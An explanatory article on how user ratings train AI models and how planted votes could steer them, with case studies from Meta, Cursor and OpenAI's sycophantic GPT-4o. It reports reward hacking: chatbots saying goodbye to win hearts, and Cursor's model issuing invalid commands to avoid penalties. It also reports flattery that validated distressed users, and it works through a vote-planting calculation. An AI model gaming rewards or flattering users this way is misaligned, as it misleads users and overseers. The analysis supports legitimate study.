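# User votes as a training signal for AI models, and how they can be manipulated

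## How a user's vote changes a model

Companies that run chatbots, AI search engines and image generators commonly ask users to rate the results, either with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer or by choosing the better of two answers shown side by side. The companies use these votes to measure their models and often to train them, so a vote in one conversation can affect the answers other people receive months later. This gives outsiders a reason to vote dishonestly. For example, a seller that wanted a model to recommend its product could organise people to approve answers that mention it.

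Companies want the votes because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A language model first learns to continue text, which makes it fluent but not useful. Its developers then need some measure of which answers people want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data (records of which answers people preferred) as a stand-in for that measure. Lambert thinks the data works so well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the family of training methods that grew out of this idea.

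Ordinary users supply only part of the data. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, under detailed written instructions and contracts that cost about half a million dollars for a small order. The data arrives in weekly batches, and buyers expect to discard much of the early work because of poor quality. Users' votes cost almost nothing and concern real questions, but no one instructs the voters or supervises their work. Companies seldom disclose how much weight these votes carry in their current models.

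### What each kind of vote records

The simplest kind is the thumbs vote, in which a user rates a single answer up or down. It attaches one bit of information to a question and its answer. It doesn't show what the user would have liked better, and users don't all apply the same standard. One person may vote an answer down for a factual error, and another because they disliked its tone. Reaction buttons such as a heart record even less, because they offer only approval. A missing heart may mean that the reader disapproved or never thought of pressing anything.

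A pairwise vote is a user's choice of the better of two answers shown together. Both answers respond to the same question, so a hard question or an ill-tempered voter affects both similarly and matters little to the comparison. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on these comparisons and keep separate ratings, such as a score from one to five, as supplementary information. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale with no tie in its early RLHF work, but trained only on which answer was preferred. Image generators collect the same kind of data, and users barely notice. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and uses the customer's pick to tune its models.

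The answer that wins a pairwise vote may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other, but a model can learn something from the choice. The two answers may also be nearly identical. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once showed him, so similar in content that he uses it as an example of how noisy this data can be.

### The "better than Google" vote

Users of an AI search product can also be asked whether its answer was "better than Google." This resembles a pairwise vote, since it names a winner and a loser, but the product usually records only its own answer because it never fetched Google's results. The user compared the answer with a page open in another tab, or with a memory of what Google tends to return. A full comparison requires a record of every response the user compared. Under the *Feedback* policy for its developer site AI Studio, Google stores all the responses it showed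 the user together with the user's choice, so that it can understand the context.

Training methods that use pairs need both the preferred text and the rejected one. Without the rejected text, a developer can use a "better than Google" vote only as a good-or-bad label on one answer, much like a thumbs vote, or as a product statistic ("our answers beat Google 60% of the time this month"). Sending the question to Google afterwards would not reliably show what the voter compared the answer with, because search results change and the voter may have seen different results or none at all.

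The vote is a flawed label even for a single answer, because it compares the answer with Google's performance on that question. Depending on how well Google does, a mediocre answer can be voted "better" and an excellent one "worse". The label therefore reflects the quality of Google's results as well as the answer's, but the training data does not include those results.

No known public account links this exact button to a named product or explains what happened to its votes, so the button is best left unattributed. The nearest candidate is Hello, a search engine for software developers that later became Phind. In the discussion on its launch page, Product Hunt's *Hello Cognition*, co-founder Michael Royzen promised an "emergency 'Go to Google' button". It would take dissatisfied users to Google without asking them to rate the results. A company could count the clicks as a sign of failure,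 but Royzen announced no such plan there. Phind's launch note of February 2023, which an anonymous blog reposted under the title *Show HN*, suggests that the company wasn't relying on human votes. According to the note, Phind was having an AI generate the comparison data, reasoning that language models already reviewed answers at least as well as an average human rater.

In ChatGPT's early days, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI systems, had 100 of its raters compare ChatGPT with Google. Each rater took the five most recent informational queries from their own search history, leaving out any that needed knowledge from 2022 or later, and tried them on both systems. The raters preferred ChatGPT on 42% of the 500 queries and Google on 40%. On a separate set of 100 coding queries, ChatGPT beat Google 70% of the time.

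The first result is effectively a tie, since a gap of 210 queries to 200 is well within what chance would produce in a sample that size. These raters saw both answers, unlike most users of a "better than Google" button, but accuracy was only part of the reason for their choices. One rater, who had asked how to make risotto, was sure that Google's material was "largely accurate" but still strongly preferred ChatGPT, mostly for its concise format.

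### What companies keep when a user votes

A vote is useless for training without the text it refers to, so providers keep the conversation as well. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Even if the user has opted out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs vote, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but they can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's test page for developers. A user who clicks thumbs-down there can choose to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

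Anthropic has similar terms. Under *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its consumer plans, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user gives a thumbs up or down, and may train models on it. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. According to a separate page with the same title for commercial customers, Anthropic does not train on their data by default, but thumbs votes are an exception. Owners of team and enterprise accounts can switch off the voting buttons.

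In AI Studio, Google records the prompts, responses and uploaded files, the rating or vote, any written comment, and technical details such as which model produced the answer and with what settings. In the Gemini app, turning off the "Keep activity" setting normally keeps a user's future chats out of model training. If that user then sends feedback, however, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to collect the last 24 hours of chats along with it, including uploads and data from connected apps. Specially trained reviewers examine this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

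These terms all permit companies to train on votes, but they don't establish that any particular vote trained any particular model. Lambert notes that some applications use such votes only to compare models. The terms still matter for manipulation in two ways. A voter supplies the user's side of the conversation as well as the vote, so someone with an agenda can influence most of the training example. Separating votes from accounts protects privacy, but it also makes it harder to notice later that forty votes came from one person, unless a filter has already checked for that. OpenAI and Anthropic describe no such filter in these policies, while Google mentions detecting fraud and abuse in general terms.

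### Choosing between versions of a model

The least direct way that votes change a model is by helping a company choose between versions, without any training on the votes. The company gives different versions to different users, or shows two versions' answers side by side, and releases the one that gets more approval. Websites have long tested new designs this way, and public rankings such as Chatbot Arena use votes to compare models from different companies. The votes don't alter any model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but together they determine which version the public gets, including its side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that had gone through such a test.

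Twenty dishonest votes among a hundred thousand will rarely change a release decision. The other two routes turn individual votes into training examples, so a few dishonest votes can have more influence there.

### Training a reward model

Developers train a second model, called a reward model, on votes to predict how well people will rate an answer. It usually starts as a copy of a language model, modified to output a single number, the score.

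To get from votes to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score $s$ and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

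The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning a vote against B. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Inverting the formula turns votes into scores. If A wins a share $p$ of its votes against B, its lead is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

A reward model has to produce such scores for answers on which nobody has voted, so developers fit it to many votes at once by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, the loss is

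$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores two points lower. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, and pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order influence the adjustment most. The same method works for thumbs votes if the developer treats $\sigma(r(x,y))$ as the chance of a thumbs-up. The loss is then $-\ln \sigma(r(x,y))$ for an up vote and $-\ln(1 - \sigma(r(x,y)))$ for a down vote.

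The reward model can then do the work of the voters. The chatbot's model writes answers to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because any reward model has flaws that a long enough search will find, developers also charge a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The quantity they maximise is

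$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{drift from the starting model}$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A cheaper variant skips the reinforcement learning: the product generates several answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

In either form, the reward model is designed to generalize from the votes to questions people didn't vote on, and it does this with dishonest votes as much as with honest ones.

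### Tuning directly on the votes

Preference tuning is any training step that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023, does this on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and watches how far the model under training has moved away from it. For an answer $y$, that movement is

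$$h(y) = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the frozen copy does. A positive $h$ means that training has made the answer more likely. The DPO loss puts this quantity where the reward model's score stood before:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

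At the start, $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as $h$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $h$ for the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between these two values, it can fall even while both answers become less likely, as long as $h$ falls more for the rejected answer.

DPO cannot use a thumbs vote or a "better than Google" vote, because each comes with one answer and the formula requires two. A developer can sometimes build pairs from separate ratings. Lambert describes a common method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a question with a randomly chosen lower-rated answer to the same question. But chatbot users rarely rate several answers to one question.

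For single labels, Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), preference tuning on single answers marked good or bad. The name comes from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs such a reference point because it has no rejected answer to compare with. It uses $z$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its frozen copy on average. For an answer marked good and an answer marked bad, the losses are

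$$L_{\text{good}} = \lambda_g\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(h(y) - z))\big] \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_b\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta\,(z - h(y)))\big]$$

The first loss falls when the answer's likelihood rises by more than the average drift, and the second falls when it rises by less than that or drops. The developer can use the weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ to correct an imbalance, such as nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. Under KTO, a single "better than Google" click is therefore enough to make an answer more likely, even with no record of what Google returned.

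### Errors, biases and planted votes

Votes can mislead training in several ways, and more data fixes only one of them, random error. People press the wrong button or choose between two answers that hardly differ, but these errors go in every direction and cancel out as votes accumulate. A measured share of 40% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 11 percentage points with 20 votes and less than 0.2 points with 100,000.

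Collecting more votes gives a more precise measure of the biases that honest raters share, but does not reduce them. Lambert says that raters favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. He also passes on a question from John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, given the pull towards sycophancy. Paid projects can give the two jobs to different people, but when users vote, the person who wrote the prompt is always the judge.

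A planted vote is cast to steer the system rather than to report the voter's preference. Like biased votes, planted votes all push the system in the same direction, but the voters also choose where to cast them. That choice causes most of the damage, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose an AI search product has collected 100,000 honest votes on whether its answers are better than Google's, and 60% of them are "better". One question, which asks for a recommendation in a narrow product category, has only 20 honest votes, 8 of them "better". A seller then plants 20 "better" votes on answers to that question that recommend its product. The scores below are Bradley-Terry scores, with Google's unseen answer fixed at zero.

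| | Honest votes | Share "better" | Score | Share with 20 planted votes | Score with 20 planted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100,000 | 60.00% | +0.405 | 60.01% | +0.406 |
| The product question | 20 | 40% | -0.41 | 70% | +0.85 |

Someone watching only the overall figure would not notice the planted votes, but on the product question they have flipped the verdict from "usually worse than Google" to "usually better". Raising the overall share from 60% to 70% would take more than 33,000 planted votes, while 20 were enough to raise the share by 30 points on the question that mattered to the seller. The number needed grows with the honest votes on that question and is unaffected by the other 100,000 votes.

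Training can widen the difference. Suppose a reward model reproduces the two scores for the product question exactly, an alternative answer without the recommendation scores zero, and the untuned model gives the two answers equally often. Maximising the score minus the drift penalty then makes each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the tuned model would recommend the product 31% of the time on the honest votes alone and 84% with the planted votes added.

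In real systems, a reward model does not keep a separate tally for each question, so honest votes on similar questions limit how far manipulated votes can raise an answer's score. Developers also rarely train a model to the exact optimum. But because the reward model generalizes across questions, it can also spread a planted preference to similar questions that the manipulators never voted on. Experiments are needed to measure how far these effects offset each other. A large total number of honest votes does not by itself protect topics that few people rate, which often include narrow product questions.

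Any safeguard therefore has to check votes topic by topic. If honest users answered "better" 40% of the time, a run of 20 "better" votes would occur by chance about once in 90 million tries. A check on that one question would flag the run immediately, but the overall share of "better" votes would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

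## Meta's heart reactions: training on millions of users' ratings

Few companies have publicly described how they train a chatbot on its users' reactions, and Meta has given the fullest account. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one signal, a heart emoji, from its collection to the live test of a retrained model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer they like and pick the heart, and about one message in a thousand receives one.

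### Why Meta chose the heart

The team wanted a signal that users give often enough to train on, that clearly means approval, and that correlates with long-term use. To check the last criterion, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in the second week, adjusting for how much each had used the chatbot on the first day. Users whose share of hearted answers was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

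This is modest evidence for preferring hearts. Users heart only 0.1% of answers on average, so the estimate depends on the small minority who leave any hearts. People who already like chatbots may also leave hearts and come back, whatever the quality of the answers. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical stand-in for satisfaction and admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

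### Training and testing P[Love]

They then trained a reward model, named P[Love], to estimate the chance that an answer would receive a heart. It started as an 8-billion-parameter model from Llama 3, Meta's family of language models. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. An answer that the user liked but didn't mark therefore got the same label as a bad one.

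A million randomly chosen messages would have included only about 1,000 hearts. The team raised that number to 100,000 by making hearted answers roughly 110 times as likely to enter the training set as answers without a heart. Each heart therefore had much more influence than its rarity suggests.

Users give a heart to a single answer, while reward models usually train on pairs, so the team ran a small experiment to measure how much accuracy a model loses without pairs. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, deleted one answer from each pair at random and labelled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. The experiment probably underestimates the loss, because its labels came from people who had seen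 both answers, and a Meta AI user sees only one.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. In tests on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example, it scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average P[Love] score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts when that version went live. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to stop the release of a version that users would like less.

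However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to collect hearts. A score can predict hearts well among ordinary answers but become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it. The team also found that P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and they expected it to improve only tone and style.

### What the extra hearts cost

To retrain the chatbot, the team combined P[Love] with two reward models based on expert annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chatbot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts. P[Love]'s prompts came from ordinary users, for example, while the safety model's were written to provoke harmful answers.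 An answer that scored well on P[Love] did not also have to score well on helpfulness.

The weight on P[Love] was zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
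|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

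The 28% rise is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% rise amounts to about 97 extra hearts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised users, not prompts, and one user can leave many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score is based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which only differences between scores have meaning. If the scores keep that scale, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, so the paper's claim to have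 raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is too generous.

### Saying goodbye for hearts

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The farewell did not cause the user's satisfaction, but P[Love] scored farewells higher because they were correlated with hearts, and training on its scores produced more of them. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish and the aggressive version repeatedly says goodbye. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

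This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Han and colleagues report visible hacking only in the aggressive version, because they found no repeated goodbyes in the moderate one. But the share of answers with "bye" had nearly tripled in the moderate version too. To prevent this, they suggest counting the P[Love] score only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

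Other changes are harder to call good or bad. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be what people want. Hearts don't measure whether the answers also became more accurate or useful.

### "Occasionally adversarial" feedback

Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" without defining the term. The only such problem they discuss concerns safety. Users seldom reward a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] gave some proper refusals low scores. The team tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They ended up keeping the adversarial examples in the training data, without major filtering, and relied on the safety reward model to counteract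 them.

A safety reward model would do little against planted votes for a product, because it penalises harmful answers, and a friendly recommendation of a mediocre vacuum cleaner isn't harmful in that sense. The paper mentions no limit on how many hearts one account may contribute and no check for accounts that act together. Meta may well run such checks elsewhere, since it has long fought fake accounts on its social networks.

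Because hearts are rare, narrow topics are easier to influence. If users ask for a vacuum cleaner recommendation 10,000 times, they will leave about ten genuine hearts, so twenty planted hearts would make up two thirds of the total. Oversampling does not change that proportion. Han and colleagues did not test whether so few examples in a training set of a million would noticeably change P[Love]'s scores.

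### CharacterFlywheel: the loop repeated fifteen times

Another Meta team gave similar reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

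Each round began with conversations from the version then in use. Software removed those that failed privacy or safety rules and thinned out near-duplicates, and sampling rules kept the rest varied. No single character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. The team set this limit for variety, but it would also restrict anyone trying to steer the model through one character.

Trained annotators then compared pairs of answers, chose the more engaging one and rewrote some of the poor ones. The team fitted Bradley-Terry reward models to these choices. Next, candidate models generated several answers to each of many user prompts, and the team trained the new chat model on the answer the reward model scored highest for each prompt, provided the score was above a threshold. The team then used a little DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning against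 the reward model. Finally, the team tested the new version on live users for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one.

The cycle has to repeat because preference data goes out of date quickly. On conversations collected after its training, a reward model typically predicted the annotators' choices with 55% to 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Once those conversations were added to its training data, its accuracy on them rose above 70%. Newer prompts also helped. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's traffic produced 10.6% more activity per engaged user than one trained on prompts from older versions.

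Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do, such as leaving a heart or a thumbs-up, or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, which they used as extra scores for picking the best of several answers. They judged the user signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give their thumbs-up to the final answer instead of a useful clarifying question that came before it, so models trained on these votes favoured wordy answers over questions. Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes, and rewarding them encouraged sycophancy. Romantic role-play and image requests drew very different proportions of positive votes, so a model could predict votes from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. The user's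 mood from earlier turns also affected the predictions.

Paid annotators' judgments are noisy too. The team had three annotators judge the same pairs. Training raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting one randomly chosen annotator's label only from 59.0% to 60.2% at best, but on pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Single annotators' labels were good enough to train on, but too noisy to measure whether the training had worked. A company that tests its reward model on individual users' votes could have the same problem.

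### A failed version and the safeguards that followed

The team measured the breadth of engagement, meaning how regularly users engaged during the test week, and its depth, meaning how much activity each engaged user generated. The table shows both alongside the reward model's win rate, or how often it scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

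| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | -0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | -2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
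| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The reward model's scores on user traffic suggested that V12 was the best version yet, but depth fell in the live test. Nie and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that training had exploited quirks of the reward model that real users did not share. They decided to keep later win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%.

The ceiling is a rough guide at best. V11 exceeded it without harm, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth despite exceeding it at 68.1%. The difference between the two win rates is a clearer warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version, although one failure among eight releases is weak evidence for a rule.

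As safeguards on style, the team also discarded pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emoji, and tracked which habits went along with high scores. Even when they hid all emoji from the reward model, the average number per answer rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of the conversation so far. The text of users' conversations can therefore shape a model even in features that the reward ignores.

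### Engagement is not quality

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions released after launch improved both breadth and depth. But in their detailed results, six versions had positive estimates on both measures, and only four improved both by more than chance would explain.

Some of those gains came from image generation rather than training on preferences. V9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about all of V9's gain. V10 added images that the model generated unprompted, and the team calls these the main driver of that version's gain. People may have returned for the pictures without finding the conversation any better.

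The best-known quality result is a rise in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The rise came between V2 in March 2024 and V6 in July, before the public launch, so training on the public's reactions cannot have caused it. It also looks more like a recovery than a new ability, since the Llama 3 model the team started from scores 87.5%, and V14, the last version with a reported score, reached 86.7%. The 59.2% figure is uncertain too, because Nie and colleagues put V2 at about 75% elsewhere in the paper.

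Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% of answers in V2 to 5.8% in V8, according to an AI judge. Nie and colleagues credit the paid annotators, who marked violations and rewrote those answers. Before launch, annotators also compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the share who preferred Meta's model rose from 38.5% to 46.2%. Nie and colleagues report no such comparison after launch. Between V8 and V14, the score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% to 55.8%, while mathematics scores rose slightly. Engagement can therefore grow while another ability declines, although weaker programming may matter little in a companion app.

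### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

The code editor Cursor trains on users' actions much faster than Meta did. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple rule: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

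$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor handles over 400 million Tab requests a day, and it needed at most two hours to release an updated model and gather the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Multiplied together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

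Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In a live test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company gives no margins of error. The model also learned to exploit two loopholes in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model began to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also began to ask too many clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs models had the opposite problem and undervalued such questions. Cursor fixed both loopholes, and Jackson and colleagues argue that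 such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test.

That argument assumes that users want working code. A group that wanted Cursor to suggest the group's own software library could accept every suggestion that used it, and Cursor doesn't describe a check for this in either of its accounts. Cursor tests each new Composer version for lost programming ability before release, but a model that favours one library could pass that test.

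Some developers rely on signals that take more work to fake, or keep users' reactions out of the reward. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a code completion model on the code that programmers finally left in place, without using rating buttons. Acceptance of its suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Misleading this system would require writing and keeping code, which takes more effort than a click. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft has another AI model grade the suggestions during training. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the company uses accepted and dismissed suggestions to compare versions in live tests. A small group of dishonest users would have little effect on the totals in those tests.

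## OpenAI's thumbs votes and the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often. OpenAI had a worse result in April 2025, when it added thumbs votes to ChatGPT's training. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI mentions no attack or planted votes. The votes came from ordinary users who approved of agreeable answers.

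### Release and rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and more detailed of its two accounts. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which is more dangerous than praise when someone is in distress.

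Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published a first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By late that day every user was back on the older model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

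The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and this version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### The new reward signal

OpenAI first trains each update on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning with a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

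OpenAI has not published the weights or explained what the primary signal measures, but an invented example shows how such a weakening can work. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. The two signals' weights add up to 100%, the model gives both answers equally often before training, and the penalty for drift, $\beta$, is 0.5.

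| Weight on thumbs votes | Frank answer's lead in the combined score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 12% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 27% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | -0.25 | 62% |

At a weight of 20%, the thumbs signal more than doubles flattery even though the combined score still favours the frank answer, so it can change what users see without outweighing the primary signal.

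### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users. It compared the versions on thumbs votes, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one of a handful of candidates, known internally as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

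After talking to the model, some expert testers told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the users in the test liked it. The company later said this was the wrong call.

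The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of vote as the training. Meta's live test of its V12 character model had revealed a failure because real users' preferences differed from the reward model's scores. In OpenAI's test, however, users liked the behaviour that the thumbs signal had probably encouraged.

It is less clear why people approved of the model in the test but complained about it a few days later. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may enjoy compliments at first and tire of them after several conversations, but a vote on a single answer records only the first reaction. The people who complained may also have been a different group from those who voted. The newspaper calls them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and they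 may not represent the majority.

Later events support that second explanation. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing a personality they were attached to, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour. Altman promptly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

### How far OpenAI blames the votes

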